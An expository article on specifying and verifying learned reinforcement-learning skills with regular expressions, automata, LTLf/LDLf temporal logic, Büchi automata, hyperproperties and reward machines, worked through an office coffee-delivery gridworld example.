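# Specifying and checking learned reinforcement-learning skills with regular languages and temporal logic

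## Skills, events and traces

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. A skill, such as fetching coffee and bringing it to an office, is a behaviour learned in this way that engineers can reuse as one step of a larger task. Many requirements for a skill concern order. For example, a robot must collect the coffee before it reaches the office, and it must not break anything on the way. Computer science has exact notations for such requirements, chiefly regular languages and temporal logic, and methods for checking whether a system meets them. Engineers can train a skill towards a requirement written in one of these notations and can check a finished skill against one.

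### The environment, the policy and the skill

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step. A discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₖ is the reward for the k-th step. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know p or r beforehand, so it has to learn from experience which actions lead to more reward.

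Actions in an MDP last one time step, which makes it awkward to plan in units like "open the door". In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced a longer unit, the option, which has three parts: a set I of states in which it may start, a policy π to follow while it runs, and a stop condition β, where β(s) is the probability of stopping on arrival in state s. Their door-opening option may start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. Because an option has a definite start and end, a planner can run options in sequence or choose among them much as it would among single actions. From here on, a skill is an option whose policy the agent has learned.

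The running example is a five-place version of a standard test environment, the office gridworld in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). A hall opens onto an office. The robot can get from the hall to a kitchen with a coffee machine through either a plain passage or a gallery. The gallery has a decoration on the floor, which the robot breaks if it enters. Each move takes the robot to a neighbouring place, and the state of the MDP is the robot's current place. The skill "bring coffee to the office" starts in the hall. It stops when the robot reaches the office after collecting coffee, or after six moves if that hasn't happened.

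### From runs to traces

The requirement about coffee and decorations is stated in terms of events, which are named facts that are true or false at a time step. The events in this example are c (coffee collected), o (at the office) and d (decoration broken). A labelling function L decides which events hold at each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues let L depend on the old state, the action and the new state, but here it depends only on the new place. L gives {c} for the kitchen, {o} for the office, {d} for the gallery and the empty set ∅ for the hall and the passage. A run's trace is the sequence of event sets it produces, one per move.

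| Run | Places entered after leaving the hall | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Clean delivery | passage, kitchen, passage, hall, office | ∅, {c}, ∅, ∅, {o} |
| Delivery with breakage | gallery, kitchen, passage, hall, office | {d}, {c}, ∅, ∅, {o} |
| Office too early | office, hall, passage, kitchen, passage, hall | {o}, ∅, ∅, {c}, ∅, ∅ |

In the last run, the robot wastes two moves visiting the office empty-handed, and the six-move limit ends the run one move short of a delivery.

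A trace records only the events that the designer chose to name, so it leaves out where the robot stood when none of them happened. If the designer had listed c and o but not d, the clean delivery and the delivery with breakage would have the same trace, and no requirement on traces could accept one and reject the other. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), which still uses the coffee task, gives the general condition that the labels must keep enough of the history to determine from the trace what reward is due and whether the run is over.

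### What a score leaves out

The most common way to grade a robot is the success rate, the share of runs that complete the task. If success means that the coffee reached the office, a delivery that breaks a decoration counts the same as a clean one.

Adding up rewards can instead lose the order of events. Suppose the reward is 1 for each c or o and −1 for each d. The clean delivery earns 2 and the one with breakage earns 1, which ranks them correctly. But the run with the early office visit also earns 2, although no coffee arrived. With discounting, this run earns more than the clean delivery. It earns 1 + γ³, while the clean delivery earns γ + γ⁴, which is smaller by a factor of γ (1.73 against 1.56 when γ is 0.9). A robot that spends its six moves going back and forth between hall and office earns 3 before discounting without ever visiting the kitchen.

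A careful designer would give a reward of 1 for a clean delivery and 0 otherwise. The average reward over many runs is then the share of clean deliveries. This is useful, but it doesn't distinguish broken decorations from missing coffee. Anyone repairing the skill, or deciding whether to use it near the decorations, needs to know which failure occurred.

A success label alone doesn't show whether a robot caused harm or had to retry a step while completing a task. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 2,300 recorded manipulation episodes by real robots from 23 sources and labelled each one for completion, harmful events such as collisions and spills, and retries. The robots completed the task in 58% of the episodes. In 38.9% of those successes, the robot did some harm, had to retry a step, or both. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the first labelling from video,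 and people reviewed about half of it. Several of the sources are datasets about robot failures, so the percentages describe this collection and not robots in general.

The omission also affects training. In a simulated task of putting objects into a basket, the same researchers deliberately disturbed a robot and then trained new policies to imitate selected recordings. When they selected by success alone, 57–58% of the chosen recordings contained harm or retries. With 12,000 frames of training data, the resulting policy did harm in 40.1% of test runs, compared with 31.9% for a policy trained on the recordings with the best quality scores. With 47,000 frames, the difference nearly vanished (32.5% against 30.4%). Their quality score, which runs from 0 to 5, is more informative than a success label, but it is still a single number that doesn't distinguish a completed task with minor harm from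 one with a single retry (both score 4.5).

### Why order needs memory

In both the clean run and the run with the early visit, the robot makes the same move from the hall into the office. A reward r(s, a, s′) that depends only on this move must have the same value in both runs, so it cannot express the clean-delivery reward. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove described this problem in *Rewarding Behaviors*, using a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it earlier. Such a reward is a function of the history, "not of the state alone", but the standard methods for computing good policies assume that rewards do not depend on history.

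A policy that sees only the robot's place has the same difficulty. The right move from the hall is into the passage before the robot collects coffee and into the office afterwards, so this policy can choose correctly both times only by chance. Only one clean delivery is possible within six moves, and it requires leaving the hall once in each direction and the passage once in each direction. The policy does best by choosing either direction with equal probability at each of these four moves, which succeeds in one run out of sixteen. A policy that also remembers whether the robot has collected coffee succeeds every time.

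The stop condition "at the office with coffee" also needs this memory, because the robot's location alone does not show whether it has coffee. Sutton and colleagues allowed for this with a more general kind of option, whose policy and stop condition can depend on everything that has happened since the option began. They also needed it for time limits, because the state does not include how long the option has been running.

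One remedy is to add the missing history to the state. Five places, each with or without coffee collected, make ten states, which solves the problem of order. (Recording the breakage takes one more bit.) Extending the state by hand is easy in this example but generally hard, particularly if the enlarged set of states must stay small. Bacchus and colleagues therefore wrote the rewarded behaviour as temporal logic formulas and had an algorithm construct the extra memory. In much later work, a finite-state machine that reads the trace provides this memory.

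The question of which requirements a finite machine can check is older than reinforcement learning. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, asked which properties of an input history a device with finitely many internal states can register. The answer was the class Kleene called "regular events", built up from simple ones by choice, succession and repetition. (Kleene's "event" is a property of the whole history, so it corresponds here to a requirement on traces, not to a single fact like c.) Kleene invited suggestions for a more descriptive word than "regular", but "regular" is still used. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed reasoning about programs in terms of what holds throughout an execution and what must eventually follow, and named robot-driving programs among the systems this would cover. In the early 1980s Clarke and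 Emerson, and separately Queille and Sifakis, developed model checking, which automatically compares a finite model with such a requirement. The options framework of 1999 supplied the unit of behaviour to which these methods could apply.

### Four claims about a skill

Suppose an engineer writes the requirement "coffee before office, and no breakage" and reports that the robot's skill "satisfies the specification". That report could mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

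The claim that a skill meets its specification may mean only that the engineer trained the skill with rewards derived from that specification. Some learning methods do carry a guarantee. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that Q-learning with a table of values reaches an optimal policy in the limit if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. No actual training run does that, and the guarantee no longer holds once a neural network replaces the table. Even an optimal policy may still fail often if the task is hard enough. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) separate training from satisfaction. They define a skill as meeting its specification if, from every permitted starting state, it reaches one of its exit states within a time limit with at least a stated probability. They choose rewards that encourage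 this, estimate the probability that the trained skill achieves, and revise the specification when the skill falls short.

A stronger claim is that the skill has been proved correct in a model. The theorem concerns a policy and an MDP together, for instance "from the hall, this policy makes a clean delivery in this MDP with probability at least 0.95", and it covers every run that the model permits, including rare ones. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the main reason for wanting such proofs, which is that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. It also points out that a policy can be robust at each step and still end up in an unsafe state, because small errors accumulate over a long run. The theorem does not establish that the model fits the building. If a caretaker sometimes locks the passage and the model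 has no locked doors, the skill can fail to deliver the coffee even though the theorem remains true of the model.

Watching the skill run avoids that worry, at least when the runs are in the real building, and it requires no model. But a finite number of runs can miss rare failures. A skill that breaks a decoration once in 200 runs on average has about a 61% chance of completing 100 independent runs without breaking any. A single result can also combine observed runs with a proof. Neary and colleagues compute the success probability of a chain of skills in a high-level model. The computation can be exact, but its inputs are estimated from sampled runs of each skill.

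A skill whose traces satisfy the specification may still not do what people wanted. The person in the office may have wanted the coffee hot, but traces over c, o and d don't record temperature. A faulty detector may also report c for an empty cup. Someone has to think of a requirement before anyone can check it. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) add requirements to a benchmark task in which a robot puts a bowl into a drawer and closes the drawer. One of these is that every contact force on the robot stay below 140 newtons.

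People also do not always agree on what they wanted. When Navasardyan and colleagues compared their labels with human evaluators' judgements in another project, some of the disagreements were about what "success" meant. An evaluator could count lifting an object as a success even if the robot then dropped it, whereas their rule required the goal to still hold at the end.

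## Stating the expected sequence as a regular language or a formula

Mathematically, a specification is a set of acceptable traces. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the standard definition, by which a system satisfies a specification if every trace it can produce belongs to this set. The set is usually infinite, so engineers need a finite description of it, such as a regular expression, an automaton or a temporal logic formula. Often they write a formula and have software turn it into an automaton.

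### Regular expressions and automata

A regular expression builds a set of traces out of conditions on single steps. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, allow any condition on the events of one step, such as c (the robot collects coffee), ¬d (it does not break a decoration) or c ∧ ¬d (both). Larger expressions come from the three operations that Kleene identified. The expression ρ₁ + ρ₂ matches a trace that fits either part, ρ₁ ; ρ₂ matches a trace of the first kind followed by one of the second, and ρ* matches any number of repetitions of ρ, including none. The requirement for the office robot is then

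(¬d)* ; (c ∧ ¬d) ; (¬d)* ; (o ∧ ¬d) ; (¬d)*

A matching trace has a step that collects coffee, a later step at the office, and no breakage at any step. The phrase "coffee before office" leaves unclear whether the robot may visit the office before it has coffee. The expression allows this, as long as the robot later collects coffee and comes back. Replacing the first (¬d)* with (¬d ∧ ¬o)* forbids the visit without coffee.

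A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine that describes the same set of traces. It has finitely many states, one of which is the start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and each possible event set. Some states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a trace if the last step leaves the DFA in an accepting state. Four states are enough for the office robot, with "no coffee" as the start state and "done" as the only accepting state.

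| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| No coffee | Failed if d occurs; otherwise has coffee if c occurs; otherwise no coffee |
| Has coffee | Failed if d occurs; otherwise done if o occurs; otherwise has coffee |
| Done | Failed if d occurs; otherwise done |
| Failed | Failed |

The three example runs take this DFA through the following states.

| Run | Trace | State after each step | Result |
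|---|---|---|---|
| Clean delivery | ∅, {c}, ∅, ∅, {o} | no coffee, has coffee, has coffee, has coffee, done | accepted |
| Delivery with breakage | {d}, {c}, ∅, ∅, {o} | failed at every step | rejected |
| Office too early | {o}, ∅, ∅, {c}, ∅, ∅ | no coffee (three times), has coffee (three times) | rejected |

The last state also shows which failure occurred. The run with breakage ends in "failed", while the run with the early visit ends in "has coffee", one delivery short of success. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a machine with almost the same structure for their office, except that theirs ends the episode as soon as a decoration breaks.

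Regular expressions and DFAs describe the same sets of traces, the regular languages. Combining regular languages with "and", "or" or "not" always gives another regular language, and the DFA for the result is simple to build. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states gives the complement, the set of traces the original DFA rejects. Running two DFAs side by side, and accepting only if both accept, enforces two requirements at once. For example, a DFA for the delivery alone needs three states (no coffee, has coffee, done), and one for the decorations needs two (intact, broken), which makes six pairs of states. The three pairs that contain "broken" all reject whatever follows, so they can merge into one, leaving the four states above.

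These operations also make it possible to compare specifications. To check whether a strict requirement implies a lenient one, an algorithm intersects the strict DFA with the complement of the lenient one and searches for a path from the start state to an accepting state. Any such path gives a trace that satisfies the strict requirement but violates the lenient one. If no path exists, the implication holds.

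### The requirement as a temporal formula

Regular expressions have no direct way to write "and" or "not" between whole requirements, and De Giacomo and Vardi point out that simply adding these operations is costly. Even deciding whether any trace matches an expression then takes time that no fixed tower of exponentials can bound. Temporal logic has "and" and "not" from the start. The version for finite traces, LTLf, expresses the office requirement as

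F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d

Like an event, a formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first step. The temporal operators have these definitions:

- X φ ("next φ") is true at a step if there is a following step and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at a step if ψ is true then or later, and φ is true at every step before that point.
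- F φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true U φ", so φ is true at this step or a later one.
- G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F¬φ, so φ is true from this step to the end of the trace.

The office formula is easiest to work out from the innermost part outward. F o is true at any step where the robot visits the office then or later. X F o is true at any step where it visits the office strictly later. So c ∧ X F o is true at a step where the robot collects coffee and afterwards reaches the office. In the clean delivery, this happens at the second step and d never occurs, so the whole formula is true. In the delivery with breakage, G ¬d is false. In the run with the early visit, the robot collects coffee at the fourth step but doesn't visit the office afterwards, so the part beginning with F is false.

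Without the X, the formula would also accept a trace in which c and o each happen only once, in the same step. This cannot happen in the five-place building, but if the office had a coffee machine, a robot could satisfy F(c ∧ F o) just by collecting coffee there. The DFA above matches the formula with the X, because the event set {c, o} moves it from "no coffee" only to "has coffee".

At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false for every φ, even "true", because there is no next step. The weak next operator, ¬X¬φ, is true there for every φ. De Giacomo and Vardi show that G F φ and F G φ, which have different meanings on infinite traces, both reduce on finite ones to "φ is true at the last step". So if h is the event "at the charging point", an engineer who writes G F h for a skill that stops has only required it to stop at the charging point.

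A specification can also use pure-past temporal logic, whose operators refer to the current and earlier steps: Y ("at the previous step"), O ("at least once so far") and H ("at every step so far"). The office requirement becomes O(o ∧ Y O c) ∧ H ¬d, evaluated at the last step. According to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), this logic can express exactly the same sets of finite traces as LTLf, but translating a formula from either logic to the other can make it exponentially longer.

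### What each notation can express

LTLf can express all the star-free regular languages and no others. These are the languages that can be written with choice, succession and complement but without the repetition star. The office requirement is star-free even though the expression above contains stars. For instance, (¬d)* can be rewritten as the complement of "d occurs at some step".

A requirement that the robot make an even number of deliveries is not star-free. If p is the event "delivery made", a DFA needs only two states, even and odd, and changes state at each p. A regular expression for the same set is (¬p)* ; (p ; (¬p)* ; p ; (¬p)*)*. No LTLf formula can express it. If one could, replacing p with "true" throughout would count every step as a delivery and give a formula for "the trace has an even number of steps", which De Giacomo and Vardi list as a property that LTLf cannot express.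 LTLf can express some repeating patterns, such as alternating collections and deliveries, where the latest event determines which kind must come next.

De Giacomo and Vardi closed the gap with linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches ρ and leads to a step where φ is true, while [ρ]φ requires φ after every such stretch. F φ becomes ⟨true*⟩φ, and the delivery part of the office requirement becomes ⟨true* ; c ; true*⟩o. The expression E = (¬p)* ; p ; (¬p)* ; p matches a stretch that ends in a second delivery, so [E ; E*]h requires the robot to be at the charging point right after every second delivery, unless the trace ends first.

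LDLf can express all regular languages. This extra power does not make it harder, in the worst case, to decide whether any trace satisfies a formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete for both logics, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### The cost of turning a formula into an automaton

*Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, describes the usual two-stage translation from LTLf or LDLf to a DFA. The first stage builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same event set and accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. The second stage makes the automaton deterministic by tracking all the states it could be in. Each DFA state is a set of the nondeterministic automaton's states,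 and k states have 2ᵏ subsets, so the size can grow exponentially again. For a formula of length n, the DFA can therefore have about 2^(2ⁿ) states in the worst case, up to constants in the exponents.

Even a simple requirement can cause one of these two exponentials. Suppose the robot must collect coffee at the tenth step from the end. A nondeterministic automaton needs eleven states, because it can branch at any collection and count nine more steps. The trace could end at any step, so a DFA's state must record which of the last ten steps had a collection. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

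*On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) cites evidence that the double-exponential growth tends not to occur in practice. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) reports a related finding from earlier work by Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi. The smallest DFAs for LTLf formulas tended to be orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic automata that existing tools built for the same formulas, although in theory nondeterministic automata can be smaller. DFAs can be so compact partly because every regular language has a unique smallest DFA, which efficient algorithms can find.

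### Skills that never end

Some skills have no natural last step. A patrol robot, for example, may have to return to its charging point repeatedly for as long as it runs. The original linear temporal logic (LTL) has the same operators as LTLf but applies to infinite traces, where there is always a next step. A DFA cannot check such a trace, because it accepts or rejects according to the state it is in when the trace ends. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. Some definitions mark transitions as accepting instead of states, but this does not change what the automata can express. The sets of infinite traces that Büchi automata recognise are called the ω-regular languages. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that these strictly include everything LTL can express, and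 the same relationship holds between regular languages and LTLf in the finite case.

*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard classification of LTL requirements and connects it with finite traces. It uses LTLf+, a logic that applies an LTLf formula to the prefixes of an infinite trace, which are the finite traces produced by cutting it off after some number of steps.

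| Class | Robot example | LTL formula | Prefixes that must satisfy the LTLf formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Never break a decoration | G ¬d | Every prefix |
| Guarantee | Deliver coffee at some point | F(c ∧ X F o) | At least one |
| Recurrence | Keep returning to the charging point | G F h | Infinitely many |
| Persistence | Eventually stay at the charging point for good | F G h | All but finitely many |

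The class of a requirement determines what a monitor can conclude from a finite observation. One broken decoration is enough to show that the safety requirement is violated, and one delivery is enough to show that the guarantee is met. No finite observation can settle the recurrence requirement, because the robot may still return after any absence or stop returning after any number of visits. The full office requirement combines a guarantee with a safety condition. If the robot never stops, a breakage can refute this requirement at any time, but no finite observation can confirm it, because the next step might break something. If the skill stops, the monitor can decide whether the requirement was met by the end of the run.

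Deterministic Büchi automata can express recurrence but not persistence. Suppose one accepted exactly the traces in which the robot eventually stays at the charging point. If the robot is there at every step, the automaton must reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. If the robot then leaves for one step, returns and stays, the trace should still be accepted, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again after the return. If the robot instead leaves again each time this happens, it never stays permanently, but the automaton reaches accepting states infinitely often and wrongly accepts the trace.

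A nondeterministic automaton avoids the problem with two states, "waiting" and "settled". It may stay in "waiting" whatever happens, or move to "settled" at any time. "Settled" is the accepting state, but any step away from the charging point after the move permanently rejects that run. The automaton accepts if at least one choice of when to move avoids rejection.

Such choices cause trouble when the environment is random. For example, an automaton might have to choose between two branches, one that accepts if the office door turns out to be open and one that accepts if it turns out to be closed. This automaton accepts every trace. But if a controller must pick the branch before the robot sees the door, and both outcomes are equally likely, it will be wrong half the time, so a calculation based on this automaton gives a probability of one half for a requirement that always holds. *Omega-Regular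 Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata. These have an initial part and a final part, and all accepting transitions are in the final part. Once the automaton enters the final part, it stays there and has no more choices. The "waiting" and "settled" automaton has this form, and a controller can safely delay the move to "settled" until the robot has settled.

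This form is not sufficient, because the door automaton can have it too. Hahn and colleagues use a translation which guarantees that the best way of controlling the environment and automaton together also gives the highest possible probability of satisfying the requirement. In a follow-up paper, *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hahn, Perez and colleagues characterised the whole class of automata that are suitable for finite MDPs. The class includes automata that are not limit-deterministic, and they report that some of these can considerably help learning.

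Automata for infinite traces are hard to make deterministic in practice, whereas DFAs are easy to minimise. Weinhuber and colleagues give the first translation from LTL into LTLf+, which allows most of the construction to be done on DFAs. Their translation first rewrites the formula as a combination of the four classes, which can make it exponentially longer, and then converts each piece in linear time. The full translation from LTL to an automaton is still doubly exponential in the worst case.

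Büchi acceptance also sets no limit on the time between visits to an accepting state. A robot that returns to its charging point every ten steps and one that returns every ten thousand steps both satisfy G F h, even if the second robot's battery can't last that long. If the interval matters, the engineer has to include a bound on it in the specification.

### Counting, clocks and unnamed objects

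A finite-state machine has a fixed amount of memory, and some reasonable requirements need more. For example, a robot that clears tables might have to return as many cups as it took. If a DFA with k states could check this, at least two of the k + 1 traces in which the robot takes 0, 1, 2, … or k cups would leave the DFA in the same state. Say these are the traces with three and five cups. The DFA would treat every continuation of the two traces alike, so if it accepted a robot that took three cups and returned three, it would also accept one that took five and returned three. So no DFA is correct for all numbers of cups. But if the robot's tray holds at most five cups, a DFA can have a state for each number of cups on the tray.

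*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. Each transition can raise or lower a counter, and the next state can depend on whether a counter is zero. One counter is enough for the cups. It goes up when the robot takes a cup, goes down when the robot returns one and must be zero at the end. With two counters, such a machine can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of an arbitrary computer program. As a result, no algorithm can determine for every two-counter machine whether it accepts any trace, whereas a simple path search can do so for a DFA.

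The counters also enlarge the learning problem, because the agent needs their values to choose good actions. Bester and colleagues keep the number of values finite by limiting the length of a run. With a limit of 100 steps and counters that rise by at most one per step, two counters can have about 10,000 combinations of values for each state of the environment and machine. The limit also weakens the claim that counters add expressive power, because there are only finitely many traces of at most 100 steps, and every finite set of traces is regular. A very large DFA could therefore express the same traces, but the counters describe them much more compactly.

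*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language whose specifications can store values from events in variables. A specification can then require a robot that moves north by some distance to move south by the same distance next, without listing the possible distances. When the required action depends on whether a count has reached a threshold M, the paper's specification stays the same size as M grows, whereas ordinary reward machines and counting automata need proportionally more branches.

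Donnelly and colleagues tested this in a small grid of letters. The agent first reached a square showing a number N from 1 to 10, then had to visit B, then C, and then D N times. Their agent learned the task for every N. The counting automata failed for N above 3, but only because the researchers had defined them for inputs up to 3, a limit they call arbitrary. Where both kinds of machine applied, the agent learned faster using counting automata with a learning method that exploits their structure. Since N never exceeded 10, a large enough finite-state machine could also have expressed the task, so the experiment mainly supports the claim about convenience. In general, the kind of machine they propose can have infinitely many states, and then the standard convergence guarantee for table-based Q-learning no longer applies. They leave open which questions about their specifications are decidable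 and whether the specifications are closed under the usual operations.

Deadlines are also hard to express because LTLf counts steps, not seconds. "Reach the office within two steps", counting the current step, is o ∨ X o ("∨" means "or"), and longer limits need more nested X operators. This works for a limit in seconds only if every step takes a known time. TLA+, a language for specifying software designs, also handles only logical time (Wayne, 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*). A 30-second deadline can instead be written as ¬t U o, where t is an event that a clock produces after 30 seconds. The labelling function then does the timing, but each deadline needs its own event, and the clock has to be part of the environment's state.

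Events must also be named in advance, so a warehouse specification that needs a separate event for each package fails when an unknown package arrives. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) replaces simple events with first-order formulas, which can contain numbers, data records, and phrases such as "there is an object that …". One step might require the robot to be within distance r of a point, hold the object with a certain ID, and carry less than 10 units of weight. No algorithm can decide satisfiability for every formula in the full logic. If the underlying theory (such as real arithmetic) is decidable, a procedure can confirm every satisfiable formula but may run forever on an unsatisfiable one.

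Olivieri and colleagues make the logic manageable by removing the operators that compare a variable's value at one step with its value at the next. Software can then replace each first-order condition with a single event and translate the remaining LTLf formula into an ordinary DFA. A solver determines which conditions are true at each step, serving as a general-purpose labelling function. Olivieri and colleagues argue that reward specifications don't need the removed operators. That seems right for their parking and robot-arm tasks, but less so for a requirement like "put back the same cup that you picked up" when the cups have no names in advance, because the fragment allows richer descriptions of each step but cannot carry an unnamed object's identity from one step to another.

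Learning remained hard even within this fragment, because the agent was rewarded only when it satisfied the whole formula, which happened rarely. Over 20 independent training runs per task, an ordinary deep reinforcement-learning method struggled on most tasks. Olivieri and colleagues added artificial experience by recomputing what would have happened from other DFA states, and by treating states the agent had reached by accident as if they had been its goals. On the hardest parking task, the agent learned a successful policy only when both techniques were used.

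### Requirements that compare several runs

All these extensions still apply to one trace at a time, so they cannot express robustness to small changes in the input. Suppose two camera images differ only by a little noise, and a robot can pass a table on the left or on the right. A robot that goes left on both images is robust, and so is one that goes right on both. An erratic robot that goes left on one image and right on the other is not robust, but each of its traces is also a trace of one of the robust robots. Any set of acceptable traces that admits both robust robots must therefore admit the erratic one.

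Requirements of this kind are called hyperproperties. A property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it applies to all of a system's possible traces taken together. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* gives optimality as another example. A single trace shows whether the robot reached its goal, but we have to compare it with other traces to tell whether the robot took the shortest route.

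The problem disappears if one image is fixed. "On every image close to this one, the robot goes left" is an ordinary safety property, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) notes that a single execution can refute it. Such local robustness gives no assurance about other images. Global robustness covers all pairs of similar inputs, but a neural network that chooses left on some inputs and right on others usually fails this strict requirement, because nearly identical inputs lie on either side of the boundary between the two choices. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore require the same output for two similar inputs only if the network's confidence on at least one of them is above a threshold. They check this by self-composition, which joins two copies of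 the network and verifies an ordinary property of the pair.

HyperLTL can compare traces because it adds "for all traces" and "there is a trace" in front of an LTL formula. According to *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020), even logics that can refer to the different possible futures of a run cannot express hyperproperties. Self-composition is enough to check a HyperLTL formula that contains only "for all traces", but mixing the two phrases makes the reasoning considerably harder.

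*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) also trains policies for the mixed case. In one example, a firefighter and a medic move through a small grid. For every path of the firefighter, there must be a path of the medic that rescues all victims, stays within range and enters no burning cell before the firefighter has put out the fire there. The method replaces "there is a path" with a function that chooses the medic's path based on the firefighter's, then rewards the agents according to how close their paths come to satisfying the formula. This makes the trained policies more likely to meet the requirement but does not prove that they do.

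Statistical requirements also concern many runs at once. Wayne gives the example of a limit on the 95th percentile of a system's response times, which no single run can violate. A single run can't violate "at least 95% of runs are clean deliveries" either. But a set of acceptable traces is still useful for this requirement, because the DFA or LTLf formula can define a clean delivery while a separate number sets the required satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run of the skill produces an acceptable trace.

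## Attaching an automaton to a skill and training on it

The right move from the hall depends on whether the robot already has coffee, which the four-state DFA for the office requirement tracks. Engineers can therefore run the DFA alongside the environment during training and give the policy the states of both as input. The combined system is the product of the environment and the automaton.

### The product, step by step

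A state of the product is a pair made up of the robot's place and the DFA's state, so a run starts in (hall, no coffee). At each step, the policy looks at the current pair (s, u) and chooses an action a. The environment moves the robot to a new place s′ with the same probability as before. The labelling function gives the events there, L(s′), and the DFA applies its transition rule δ to get from u to u′. The transition probabilities of the product are therefore

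p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns a reward of 1 when the DFA enters "done" and 0 at every other step.

Five places and four DFA states make 20 pairs, but some cannot occur. For instance, the robot is never in the kitchen with the DFA in "no coffee", because entering the kitchen counts as collecting coffee. Once a decoration breaks, no move can earn a reward, so the training run can end there, leaving eight pairs.

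| Current pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| Hall, no coffee | (office, no coffee), (passage, no coffee), (gallery, failed) |
| Office, no coffee | (hall, no coffee) |
| Passage, no coffee | (hall, no coffee), (kitchen, has coffee) |
| Kitchen, has coffee | (passage, has coffee), (gallery, failed) |
| Passage, has coffee | (kitchen, has coffee), (hall, has coffee) |
| Hall, has coffee | (office, done) with reward 1, (passage, has coffee), (gallery, failed) |
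| Office, done | none, the run ends |
| Gallery, failed | none, the run ends |

When the state was only the robot's location, the move from the hall into the office needed two different rewards. In the product, it becomes two separate moves. The move from (hall, no coffee) to (office, no coffee) earns 0, and the move from (hall, has coffee) to (office, done) earns 1. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the next one, so it is Markov. This works for any DFA, because two histories that lead to the same DFA state have the same acceptable continuations.

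Standard learning methods can then find the right behaviour. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, moving from the hall into the passage without coffee is worth 0.66, because the delivery is the fifth move and earns 0.9⁴. Moving into the office first is worth only 0.53. With coffee, the office is worth 1 and the passage 0.81, so the preference reverses. (The six-move limit strictly requires a step counter in the state too, but here the same moves are best however many steps remain.)

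The finished skill still needs the DFA and the labelling function at run time, because its policy chooses each action based on a pair of environment state and DFA state. If the detector misses the coffee, the DFA stays in "no coffee" and the policy sends the robot back to the kitchen. The product can also be large, since a DFA with 1,024 states and an environment with 1,000 states make up to about a million pairs.

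### Rewards from the automaton

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards on its transitions. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with the coffee task. Each transition can output a whole reward function over environment states and actions, though a single number is enough for the office. A machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the latest step. Machines with more states can give different rewards for different histories, if a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish those histories. The designer usually writes the machine, but algorithms can learn one from experience.

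An agent that knows the reward machine, and not just the rewards it outputs, can learn more from each step. Suppose the robot moves from the hall into the office without coffee and gets no reward. Under the machine's rules, the same move would have given a reward of 1 in the state "has coffee". Q-learning for reward machines, an algorithm by Toro Icarte and colleagues, keeps a separate table of action values for each machine state and updates all the tables after every step, so the robot can learn how to finish a delivery before it has ever collected coffee. This relies on the environment behaving the same way in every machine state. If a full cup slows the robot down, the environment's state has to include the cup.

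In their office gridworld, with four tasks and 30 independent trials, this method quickly learned to perform every task optimally. Ordinary Q-learning on the product had not found the best policies when training ended at 50,000 steps. A third method, which trained one option per event to bring about that event as soon as possible, settled on worse policies. Such an option heads for the nearest coffee machine even if another one is on the way to the office.

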